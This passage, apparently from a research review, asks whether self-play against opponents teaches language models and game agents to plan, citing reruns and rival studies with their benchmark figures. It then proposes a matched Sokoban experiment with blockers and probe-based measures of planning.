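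Language models are useful for studying this question because their reasoning is partly visible. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns in the models' writing. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. In poker, this can mean working out what would follow from folding and from calling, which is lookahead. In one poker example, the reasoning also includes an opponent model, an inference from earlier rounds that the opponent either has strong cards or bluffs consistently. Mathematics tests have no opponent to model, so the transfer to mathematics probably owes more to comparing cases than to modelling opponents.

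Training against opponents did not ensure that the models would even write out their reasoning. When the researchers removed the separate averages for each role, the models gradually stopped doing so, although the games and the self-play were the same. Their mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12%.

### Reruns and rivals in 2026

*Stratagem* reran the self-play training with the official code on Qwen3-4B-Base and found smaller gains. The average on the same eight tests rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the original. One mathematics test accounted for about half of the gain, and the score on another test fell from 50% to 45%. The developers of a competing method did the rerun, using about 30 hours of processor time, compared with about 200 hours on newer chips in the original. The rerun suggests that the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up, but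 it doesn't refute the original result.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of self-play to models that had already learned from a larger model's games. This raised their average score on 13 tests by 0.2 to 1.9 points. In the paper's other main experiment, which is more useful here, a larger model either played games against itself or solved logic, tracking and mathematics problems alone. Smaller models then learned to imitate equal amounts of its written reasoning.

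| Model | Before training | Problems solved alone | The three *SPIRAL* games | 29 families of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% |

Training on reasoning about solitary problems helped three models about as much as training on reasoning about the three original games, and it helped Mistral-Nemo by 11 points more. The solitary problems had some advantages, because 43% of them were competition mathematics, which five of the 13 tests cover, and the researchers kept only correct solutions. The larger collection of games helped three of the four models more than the solitary problems did.

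Variety seems to explain much of that collection's success. With the number of recorded games held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average for Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1% to 63.5%. Every family has an opponent, so adding one cannot explain this gain. But the small models in these comparisons learned only by imitation, so the results show what kind of reasoning is worth copying and cannot show how an opponent affects an agent that learns from reward.

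Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, turned records of a search through both players' moves into written explanations. Training on these explanations raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six mathematics tests from 24.1% to 36.6%. Explanations from a simple rule-following program raised the score to 33.9%, so almost four-fifths of the gain did not depend on the search. With the same training method, neither kind of explanation improved Llama-3.1-8B's average.

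Training without any opponent can also transfer to mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of very hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

These results fit the view that models learn to work through cases by training on hard and varied tasks, and that an opponent is one convenient source of such tasks. Training with co-players may help more when the test also involves other agents. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on cooperative and competitive games, and reports that they then did better in systems where several models work together. These findings do not transfer directly to game agents trained from scratch, because language models are trained on a great deal of human reasoning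 before they play their first game.

### A matched experiment

A fair test would keep the network and the world the same and change only the company. Suppose that every agent uses the recurrent network from the Sokoban studies and has to push boxes onto targets. In some conditions, a blocker also moves around the grid. It can stand in corridors, but it can't push boxes or stop on a target. There are four conditions:

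- Alone: there is no blocker, and the levels have more boxes or longer routes to make up for it.
- Scripted mover: the blocker replays a path recorded in an earlier game, whatever the agent does.
- Fixed trained co-player: the blocker is a trained network that responds to the agent during a game but no longer learns.
- Learning co-player: the blocker earns reward when the agent fails, and both keep learning.

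The recorded paths and the fixed networks should come from separate runs of the learning condition, in shuffled order, so that all three kinds of blocker would show a similar range of behaviour. Comparing the scripted and fixed conditions would show whether it matters that the blocker responds to the agent. Comparing the fixed and learning conditions would show whether it matters that the blocker adapts to this particular agent over many games.

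The experimenter could use a hand-written search program to match the difficulty of the solo levels to that of the blocker levels. If the program solves 40% of the blocker levels when it looks 4 moves ahead and 80% when it looks 12 moves ahead, it should solve about the same percentages of the solo levels. The experimenter would have to repeat this check during training, because the game's difficulty changes as the blocker learns. For example, the blocker might start parking in the same corridor every time, and an agent would then have little reason to plan around it.

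Each agent should receive the same number of training steps and weight updates. Training a blocker takes extra compute, so another group of solo agents should get as much compute as an agent and its learning blocker use together. After training, every agent should play the same unfamiliar levels, both without a blocker and with blockers from other training runs.

Three measures would then show how far each agent plans.

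The probe gain is the accuracy of a probe on the agent's memory minus the accuracy of the more accurate of two controls. One control reads the whole board and recent frames, and the other reads an untrained network. One set of probes should predict the agent's own route, and another should predict the blocker's next moves.

Intervention success is how often an edit produces the predicted change, minus how often a random edit does. It was 76.5 percentage points for box routes in the third layer of the Sokoban agent. The experimenter should also insert a false forecast that the blocker is about to enter a corridor. A planner should change course if its route goes through that corridor and carry on if it doesn't.

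The thinking benefit is how many more levels the agent solves when its network processes the same view several extra times before moving. The blocker must stand still during this pause, or the agent would also gain information about where the blocker is going.

The three views predict different results:

| Condition | Other agents push a learner towards planning | Strong play needs no opponent model | Hard tasks produce planning anyway |
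|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Low probe gain, intervention success and thinking benefit | No prediction, since there is nobody to model | High on all three measures |
| Scripted mover | Little higher than alone | Little probe gain for the blocker's moves, little effect of false forecasts, no added thinking benefit | As high as alone, with the blocker's path included in the plan |
| Fixed trained co-player | Clearly higher, and false forecasts change the route | Same as with a scripted mover | As high as alone, with the blocker treated like any moving obstacle |
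| Learning co-player | Highest on all three measures | Same again, with routes that are safe against most blockers | No higher than alone |

Even if strong play needs no opponent model, an agent could still plan its own route. It could plan how to move the boxes and react to the blocker only when the blocker gets in the way. Route planning and prediction of the blocker therefore need separate measures.

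The results might well fall between these columns. If all three kinds of blocker raised the measures equally, the increase would be due to moving obstacles, whether or not they respond to the agent. If fixed and learning co-players raised the measures equally, and more than the scripted mover did, responsive co-players would encourage planning but an arms race would add nothing. Only higher scores with learning co-players than with fixed ones would show that the co-players' adaptation itself encourages planning.

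The whole experiment should then be repeated with a plain recurrent network that has no map-like memory. If the signs of planning disappeared in every condition, the network's design would matter more than whether it trained with other agents. The amount of training would be manageable. Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent for 250 million steps. At that length, ten runs in each of the four main conditions would take 10 billion steps, a tenth of what the solo Adaptive Agent used with a much larger network.
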